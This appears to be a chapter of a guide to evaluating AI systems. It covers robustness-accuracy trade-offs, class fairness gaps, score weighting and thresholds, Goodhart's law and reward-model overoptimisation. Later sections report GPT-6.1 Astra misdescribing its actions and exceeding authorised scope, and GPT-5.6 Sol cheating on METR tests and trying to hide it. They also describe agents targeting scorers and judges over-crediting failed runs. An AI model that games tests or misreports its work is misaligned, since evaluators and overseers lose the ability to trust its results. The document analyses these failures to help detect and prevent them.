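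Yang and colleagues found that current methods fall well short of what their proof shows is possible, but that part of the loss in accuracy is avoidable. On photographs of house numbers, a robust training method called TRADES scored 91.9% without an attack and 54.4% under one. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised those scores to 94.1% and 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout scored 96.7% without an attack and 1.5% under one.

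More recent results also suggest that how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for robustness depends on the training method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that using stronger attacks than usual in a leading training method lowered its best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 82.1% to 77.6%, while raising its best accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7% to 50.9%. The paper's own method did slightly better on both measures than the leading method with its usual attacks, at 82.6% and 51.0%. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the top-ranked model is only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than the undefended model, although the two differ in more than their defences.

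The theoretical dispute over whether robustness must reduce accuracy is still open. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the classifiers are too simple, not because robustness requires it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. A buyer should therefore expect some loss of accuracy from a model trained to resist attacks, but need not accept a supplier's claim that a large loss is inevitable.

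Stability can conflict with accuracy too. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), high accuracy on familiar data often relies on shortcuts that stop working when conditions change. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks is an example. A classifier that ignored the ink would probably score lower on images from the clinics that supplied its training data and higher on images from clinics that don't mark lesions.

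### How adversarial training affects gaps between classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training affects some classes more than others. They trained the same type of classifier on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, and compared error rates for the classes that were hardest and easiest at the start.

| Class | Errors on ordinary images, standard training | Errors on ordinary images, adversarial training | Errors under attack, adversarial training |
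|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the standard classifier misclassified every image in all four classes. Adversarial training helped far more with cars than with cats. It lowered the error rate under attack by 66 percentage points for cars and 17 for cats, but raised the ordinary error rate by 4 points for cars and 24 for cats.

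The result for ordinary images depends on how one measures the gap. The difference between the error rates for cats and cars grew from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7, but their ratio fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7, because the error rate for cars also more than tripled. An evaluator who looked only at the ratio would conclude that adversarial training had made the classifier's error rates slightly more equal.

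Xu and colleagues considered whether the wider differences were just a side effect of lower overall accuracy. They showed mathematically that adversarial training can move errors from an easy class to a hard one. Suppose a classifier sorts cases by a single score. Scores in the easy class average −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores in the hard class average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the classes are equally common, the cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

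If an attacker can move any score by 1, the best cut-off against the attack is 0.24. With this cut-off, the classifier gets only 1.3% of unaltered cases wrong in the easy class, but 18.9% in the hard class. The attack in effect brings the classes closer together, so the tightly packed easy class needs more protection from errors, and the best cut-off moves towards the spread-out hard class.

Later work agrees that the gaps are common. *GF-Score* (2026), which offers a way to measure them in a finished model without retraining or attacking it, cites earlier findings of differences of more than 30 points between classes. *FERD* (2025) calls large gaps an inevitable result of raising overall robustness. That may be too strong, since *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several methods for narrowing them. Xu and colleagues' remedy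 limits how far any class's error rate may exceed the average. But narrowing a gap can lower overall accuracy or robustness, as *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found when it gave more weight to some classes in training.

These experiments used classes such as cats and cars rather than groups of people, so they did not measure group bias. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could give some ethnic communities weaker protection from attack, but they did not test one. The same mechanism could operate at the bank if group Y's honest payments were more varied than group X's. If a supplier retrains B to resist fraudsters, the bank should therefore repeat both the attack test and the comparison between groups.

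### Five measures on more than 500 models

Studies of one trade-off at a time leave open how all these properties vary together. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, the Stanford study that CSET summarised, measured five properties of each model:

- accuracy on familiar data
- the share of that accuracy it kept on shifted data
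- the share it kept under attack
- calibration
- its ability to recognise inputs unlike any it was built for

They used 234 existing models and trained another 287. Each model performed one of three tasks: identifying animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, or detecting tumour tissue in the Camelyon17 images.

Corso and colleagues tested whether the properties rise and fall together. They grouped the models by training approach, subtracted each group's average, and calculated R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. Most values were below 0.2, so a bank that knew only a model's accuracy could infer little about its calibration or its resistance to attack.

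There were exceptions. Models that coped better with shifted data tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks. Accuracy and resistance to attack were negatively related, which fits the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described, but the relationship was too weak to suggest that one rules out the other. Adversarial training was the only approach that consistently improved resistance to attack, but on the animal task it always came with lower accuracy and worse performance on shifted data.

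According to CSET, almost all changes to training improved only one measure. For example, adjusting a model's confidence scores after training generally improved calibration but had little effect on the other measures. The main exception in CSET's summary is pre-training, in which developers start from a model already trained on a broader task. Pre-trained models handled shifted data better, were better calibrated and recognised unfamiliar inputs better, though their ordinary accuracy was slightly lower.

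The paper is more positive about other methods than CSET's summary is. Combining the outputs of several models improved every measure except the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and raised the best overall score by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for pre-training. Training on slightly edited copies of the images also added about 0.08. CSET's summary reports no clear gain in calibration from such copies, but the paper reports that calibration improved most. The summary may describe typical models, while the paper describes the best ones. In either case, methods tend to improve one measure at a time, but some improve several.

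These results do not show how closely the properties are related in language models. The study covered only image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model can give many acceptable answers. A language model's answers can also vary between runs, which the study did not measure. Nearly all language models are already pre-trained, so a developer can't gain the same advantage by adding pre-training. Corso and colleagues did not measure fairness either. Their results are still a good reason to measure each property of a language model separately.

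### Weighted scores, thresholds and undominated options

Evaluators can combine measures of several properties in a weighted average. Corso and colleagues give their five measures equal weight. The bank could similarly combine three measures: recall, the ratio of recall under stress to normal recall, and false-alarm parity (the lower group's false-alarm rate divided by the higher group's).

| | Model A | Model B |
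|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Stress ratio | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm parity | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average with weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

A leads when the three measures are weighted equally, and B leads when recall has a weight of 0.70. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A when recall's weight passes about 0.52. Whether the bank should set the weight above or below 0.52 depends on how much it values catching fraud compared with treating its customers equally, which the test results don't measure.

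The winner can also change even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the bank measured parity as 1 minus the difference between the two false-alarm rates, instead of as a ratio. A would score almost 1.00 and B 0.98, because both differences are small in absolute terms. With equal weights, B would then beat A by 0.88 to 0.83. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because their effect depends on the scale of each measure.

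A single score is still useful because nobody can keep five results for each of 500 models in mind, and a developer who tests a new version every night needs a quick way to spot a decline. Published weights also let critics see what the evaluators cared about. A score works best when its parts share a natural unit, as they did when the bank expressed missed frauds and false alarms in euros, but there is no agreed way to put a value in euros on treating one group worse than another.

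The main objection to averaging is that a strength in one area can cancel a serious failure in another. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's safety as 1 minus its risk, where risk is the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety with equal weight would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. Eliminating the harm entirely would add only another 0.0025. They therefore leave safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. They also advise users to check the individual measures that matter for their purpose.

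Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of cancelling out. The bank's plan set two.

| | Plan requires | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud caught under stress | At least 60% | 54% (fails) | 68% (passes) |
| False-alarm parity | At least 0.8 | 0.90 (passes) | 0.45 (fails) |

Neither model passes, although one or the other ranks first under any set of weights. The bank can use the weighted average to see which model better fits its priorities, but not whether either is good enough.

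Thresholds also have drawbacks. If the threshold is 60%, a model that catches 59.9% of fraud fails and one that catches 60.1% passes, even though the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them. Each extra threshold also makes a sound model more likely to fail by chance, just as each extra metric makes an unfit model more likely to pass by chance. Thresholds are therefore best reserved for properties where a poor result would rule a system out.

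Evaluators can make a table of undominated options without setting weights or thresholds. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose a third supplier offers model C, with a recall of 0.58, a stress ratio of 0.88 and a parity of 0.85. A is better on all three, so the bank can drop C whatever its priorities, provided the differences are too large to be due to chance. A and B both stay in the table because each is better than the other on at least one measure. The more measures evaluators add, the fewer options they can eliminate this way.

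These methods work best in sequence. The bank can first remove options that miss a threshold, then remove dominated ones, and finally use weights or costs to choose among the rest.

### A release decided by a threshold

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in the company's own tests than its predecessor had. In some tests it described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

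Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. The gains and losses may be related, since an agent trained to push past obstacles may treat the need for permission as another obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

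OpenAI treated scope and honest reporting as requirements that the model had to meet whatever its other strengths. Under a weighted score, better task completion could have made up for the lapses. The news reports give no figure for the required level and don't establish whether OpenAI set it before testing, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an acceptance threshold in the strict sense or a judgement made after seeing the results. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, may have served as an informal standard, since OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

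OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes improvements in professional work, efficiency and following users' directions when producing documents. These improvements don't show how the new model performs on the tests its predecessor failed.

### What the bank can do when neither model passes

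Rejecting both models means keeping the bank's current system, so the bank should run the same tests on it. If the current system caught 45% of fraud under stress, rejecting A for catching only 54% would leave customers less protected. The bank could then adopt A as a temporary exception, with a written reason and an end date. That is more honest than lowering the threshold to 54%, which would also let later models pass with the same result.

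The cheapest option is to retune A by lowering the score above which it flags a payment, so that it catches more fraud but raises more false alarms. If its stress ratio stays at 0.90, A needs a normal recall of about 67% to reach 60% under stress. A recall of 70% would give 63%, enough to clear the threshold even at the lower end of the margin of error. It would also catch 100 more frauds, saving the bank €20,000, which would cover up to 4,000 more false alarms at €5 each. But that many would raise A's false-alarm rate from 0.3% to over 4%, so the bank should add a limit on false alarms to its plan before it retunes.

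Raising B's flagging score is less likely to help. If this halved the false alarms in both groups, parity would still be 0.45. To pass, B would have to reduce group Y's false alarms from 300 to 168 without changing group X's. The bank could use a higher flagging score for group Y alone, but it would then treat customers with equal risk scores differently and probably miss more fraud against group Y. B could also reach 0.8 by wrongly flagging another 1,050 payments from group X, but that would help nobody. The bank needs to find out why B flags group Y so often before it can tell whether a fix is possible.

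If staff checked B's flags before the bank blocked anything, a false alarm would cause a short delay instead of a refused payment. B flags 2,500 of the 100,000 payments and A flags 900, so at three minutes each, review would take 125 hours for B and 45 for A. Honest customers in group Y would still face delays more than twice as often as those in group X, and reviewers may have biases of their own. Staff also wouldn't see the frauds that B misses. Flagging payments for review is a different use from the one in the plan, so it needs its own thresholds, including a limit on how long a customer may wait.

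The bank could also use a model for only some payments. If B's gap comes mainly from purchases abroad, for example, B could block domestic payments automatically and refer foreign ones to staff. The bank would have to confirm the pattern on new payments, because if it divides the old ones in enough ways, some categories will show equal rates by chance. Using B only for group X would remove group Y's false alarms, but group Y would also lose B's protection.

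On the present results, neither model should block payments on its own. The bank should try retuning A first, because that requires only a new flagging score and a test. The bank can use the existing test payments for this, but A must then pass a test on payments that were not used to choose the score. Meanwhile, B could sort payments for review if staff can handle the volume and the delays are acceptable.

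## How a wrong metric misdirects optimisation

Once the bank starts retuning model A to catch at least 60% of fraud under stress, the stress test becomes a target as well as a measurement. The supplier will keep the changes that raise the result and drop the others. If the result is a poor guide to how much fraud the model stops in use, much of that work will be wasted or even harmful.

Some metrics are wrong before anyone optimises them. Accuracy, for example, ranks a model that flags nothing above model B, so the bank needs a different metric. Other metrics track the objective at first but stop once people or algorithms optimise them. The number of complaints may be a fair sign of how well an airline's agent serves customers until a developer discovers that hiding the complaint form reduces it. A new metric may not solve this problem, because the developer would then optimise that one.

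A metric can lose its meaning when it is optimised, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too sweeping, since some measures stay useful under heavy optimisation.

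### How accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. This metric is wrong for a system that ought to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such tests help to explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so abstaining never scores better on average than guessing, however unsure the model is.

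Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 300, while the second guesses and gets 60 of them right.

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 per error | 700 | 40 |

A developer who went by accuracy would choose the model that gives 240 false answers. The penalty in the last row reverses the ranking. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of

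*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes it worthwhile to answer only when confidence is above *t*. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains errors. They doubt that adding more tests for hallucination would help much, because a model that learned to abstain would lose points on all the better-known benchmarks.

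"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to established benchmarks and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. If this threshold is secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and the ranking depends on a number that only the evaluator knows. If it is stated, evaluators can also raise it in steps and check that the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer mistakes each time.

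The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm an error would do, which is greater for a dose of medicine than for a baggage allowance. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold in a general benchmark will be somewhat arbitrary, and that three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") leave out the size of an error. A penalty can also reward a system for never answering. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a system that answers all 1,000 questions and gets 700 right scores −200, while one that never answers scores zero. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of questions answered.

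### Four ways a sound metric can fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms by which optimisation can make a metric diverge from the objective it is meant to measure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that these often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is a matter of luck. Suppose the true quality of many models follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Each model's score equals its true quality plus independent noise, which is also normal with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a model with a given score is then

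score × variance of quality/(variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise have equal variances, a model chosen for a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2, which is also its expected score on a fresh test. The other 2 points are, on average, luck. A test with four times as many cases would cut the variance of the noise to a quarter, and a score of 4 would then imply an expected quality of 3.2.

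A higher score still implies higher expected quality, so the evaluator is right to pick the top scorer but would be wrong to expect a quality of 4. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation takes a system into a range where the earlier relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. An airline might find that its agents take between 4 and 10 minutes per request and that the faster ones get better reviews. A developer who keeps cutting the time could end up with an agent that closes every conversation after 30 seconds. The relationship may always have been a curve that looked straight between 4 and 10 minutes, or conditions may change at some point, for example when a conversation becomes too short to include an identity check.

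*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up. The airline can estimate the noise in its reviews from existing data, but those data contain no 30-second conversations.

In causal failure, someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the objective. Suppose agents that consult the airline's refund policy more often make fewer wrong refunds, because careful agents do both. If a developer rewards each consultation, an agent may learn to open the policy before every reply and ignore it. Consultations then increase while wrong refunds stay the same. This can happen even if the developer's original observation was correct. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner who knows exactly how windy a site is builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

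Adversarial failure involves someone with a different goal. Suppose the bank pays B's supplier a bonus if recall exceeds 90%, and also lets the supplier run the form on which customers report fraud. B catches 850 of 1,000 frauds. If the supplier makes the form so long that customers report only 50 of the 150 frauds B missed, recorded recall rises from 85% to 94% (850 of 900), although B stops no more fraud than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

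The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. More test cases would reduce the effect of luck on B's score, but would not stop the supplier from discouraging reports.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer and so serves as a proxy for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how this proxy fails when developers optimise against it for too long.

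Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, and then optimised GPT-3 series language models against the proxies using two methods. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher proxy scores.

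With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. A developer who watched only the proxy would have had no sign that anything was wrong. For best-of-*n*, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the responses have moved from those the language model gave originally. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly further optimisation eats into the gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the curve gives these values.

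| Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which is 5 here. It falls to zero at 10, and beyond that the responses are worse than they would be without optimisation. These values of α and β are illustrative and keep the arithmetic simple. Reaching a distance of 5 with best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, whereas the experiment stopped at 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces the second *d* with log *d*.

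Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results from up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results.

Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score fell, because with such noise a higher proxy score always implies higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training labels also reduced the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the proxies were little better than chance.

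The experiment measured only the gap between the proxies and the gold model, so it doesn't show how well the gold model reflects what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

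Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gain in gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the gain by only 41%.

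A plain logarithm fitted some of the results almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. According to the theory, the data also limit how much optimisation is useful. Once *d*² exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the data contain too little information to support further gains, so a developer with few comparisons should stop early. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test this with human preferences.

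### Whether every proxy eventually fails

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavily optimising a proxy metric depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, further optimisation is useless, and in the strong form it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to metrics whose errors are related to true quality, and also describes a benign form.

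The benign form occurs when quality and error both follow normal distributions and quality varies more than error does. As the evaluator demands higher scores, expected quality keeps rising. At high scores, it is about

score × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is positive if better systems tend to have larger positive errors. If *a* is 4, *b* is 1 and *c* is 0, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of quality.

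Among systems selected for their high scores, the correlation between score and quality falls towards zero. Their scores are nearly the same, so the remaining differences are weak evidence of which system is better. An airline that picked the top five of 500 agents would get a group far better than average, but should not rely much on the order of the five.

Very large errors in a metric change the result of optimising for it. Suppose honest runs score between 0 and 10, but a bug in the grading software occasionally gives a run 1,000 points. Selecting the highest scores will then mostly select runs that triggered the bug. If the bug occurs at random, those runs will be no better than average (the weak form). If it occurs mainly when an agent skips the work, they will be among the worst (the strong form).

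Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a mathematical example of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the largest errors occur where quality is lowest. As the required score rises, expected quality falls towards its minimum. In this example, quality falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, so the relation between error and quality can matter as much as the size of the errors.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow. Since nobody can tell in advance where harm begins, they want to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

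The mathematics doesn't establish how common harmful errors are, which Majka and El-Mhamdi leave to future empirical work. It also concerns scores that can rise without limit, whereas recall can't exceed 100%. Evaluators may not need to know the danger point in advance if they can measure the objective separately and stop optimising when the objective falls. The bank can do this because it can withdraw a bad fraud model. Maier and colleagues' case is stronger for a system whose failures can't be undone.

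### When the system exploits the scoring

The research organisation METR ran into a large scoring problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the test set-up, found answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. Its cheating rate was the highest on record for a publicly tested model.

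METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (95% range 5 to 40) |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) |
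| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure ignores that the model might have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds for a person barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots, which would be a reason to doubt the scale.

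The 11.3-hour figure is most useful to a company that would reject faked work, but it isn't a reliable guide to the most the model could do. By following its standard rule, METR at least avoided choosing a favourable treatment afterwards, and by publishing all three figures it showed how much the result depended on the choice of treatment.

METR separately investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that OpenAI's agents seemed to focus mainly on how their evaluation's scorer worked.

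An agent can also get undeserved credit without exploiting a bug, because the grader may make mistakes. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge from the log of a run whether the agent succeeded. The log may contain a polite and confident confirmation of a booking that never went through. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pass such runs by comparing their verdicts with the real outcomes.

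On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, a judge with a general rubric passed 17.3% of failed runs. A judge whose rubric the researchers had refined against known outcomes passed 11.5%. This is a reduction of a third, although the researchers describe it as about half, and it reflects a difference of only three runs. The same small model (7 billion parameters) served as both agent and judge. The study is therefore better evidence that judges pass failed runs than that the refined rubric fixes the problem.

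These errors matter most when developers use the judge to choose between agents. Suppose a plain-spoken agent completes 60% of its tasks, and the judge passes all of its successes and 10% of its failures. The judge will report a success rate of 64%. A more polished agent completes only 55%, but the judge passes all of its successes and 40% of its failures, for a reported rate of 73%. A developer who trusts the judge will keep the worse agent. An evaluator can't correct the second agent's score using the judge's error rate on the first, because the rates differ.

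### How developers can game robustness scores

Developers can also raise a robustness score without making a system more robust, most easily by training it on the disturbances in the test. Suppose B's supplier learns that the bank's stress test relies heavily on removing the field for recent spending, and retrains B on thousands of payments without that field. B's recall under stress rises from 68% to 80%. The bank then tries a disturbance it has never disclosed, shop codes in an outdated format, and finds that the old and new versions of B both catch 65% of fraud. The retraining has fixed a real weakness, which is useful if that field often fails, but the 80% no longer indicates how well B detects fraud under other faults.

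A supplier can also improve the ratio of stressed to normal recall by making the model worse in normal conditions. B catches 85% of fraud normally and 68% under stress, a ratio of 0.80. If the supplier removed the recent-spending field from the model, an outage of that field would no longer affect it. B might then catch 70% normally and 68% under stress. The ratio would rise to 0.97, but the bank would miss 150 more of every 1,000 frauds in normal conditions and catch no more under stress.

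An agent can also score 1 for outcome consistency across repeated runs by storing its first answer to each request and returning it whenever the same request arrives, even if many of the answers are wrong. Rewording the requests between runs would stop it from reusing stored answers. Published attacks have the same weakness as published disturbances, since a developer can tune a defence to withstand them and leave it open to others. Similarly, some earlier defences looked strong only because standard attacks could not search them properly for weaknesses.

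### Checks on a metric and their limits

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework warns evaluators about Goodhart's law. According to Marks, it recommends using several complementary methods and testing in the real world, rather than relying only on benchmarks. The methods need different weaknesses, because otherwise the same trick may work against all of them.

The bank can withhold some measures from developers, as it did with the outdated shop codes. If the known score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the improvement probably doesn't extend far beyond the known test. A hidden test also gives a fairer estimate for a model chosen for its high score, because the luck that raised that score is unlikely to recur. But a hidden test becomes less useful each time the bank reuses it, and it can share a flaw with the known one. If a long form discourages customers from reporting fraud, every test that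 relies on their reports will overstate recall.

Evaluators can also pair each metric with one that would get worse if someone gamed the first, such as recall with the false-alarm rate, or the stress ratio with the number of frauds caught. The supplier's long form raised recall, but it also cut the number of recorded frauds from 1,000 to 900. That fall would give the bank a reason to investigate, but it would not prove gaming, since fraud does sometimes decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies could make optimisation safer, but they have not tested the idea. Combining three judges would not help much if they all preferred fluent text.

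Evaluators should also read the logs of the highest-scoring runs, because large scoring errors collect there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs exploit a bug that gives them the top scores. A random sample of 50 runs has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, whereas all of the top 50 runs would be exploits. Reading the top runs is less effective when an exploit produces ordinary scores, or when a model hides what it did, as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to. Reviewers should therefore check the database or files that the agent was supposed to change, as well as its account of the work.

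Replacing a test removes the advantage of having studied the old one. Gao and colleagues calculated how much a similar renewal might help with reward models. If developers divided reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and trained a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the final gain would increase by

β × *d* × ln *k*

With β at 0.1, a total distance of 5 and four stages, that is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which the researchers did not test. Renewal also would not reduce the regressional part of the problem, and new tests make it hard to compare results over time. The bank can run the old and new tests once on the same model to tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse model.

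Comparing test results with real outcomes is the most direct check, but also the slowest. If losses fall after the bank adopts A, this may be because thieves have moved to another bank. The bank could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning cards to A or the current system for several months. Even then, a few large thefts could determine the result, and the bank would have to allow for late and missing fraud reports.
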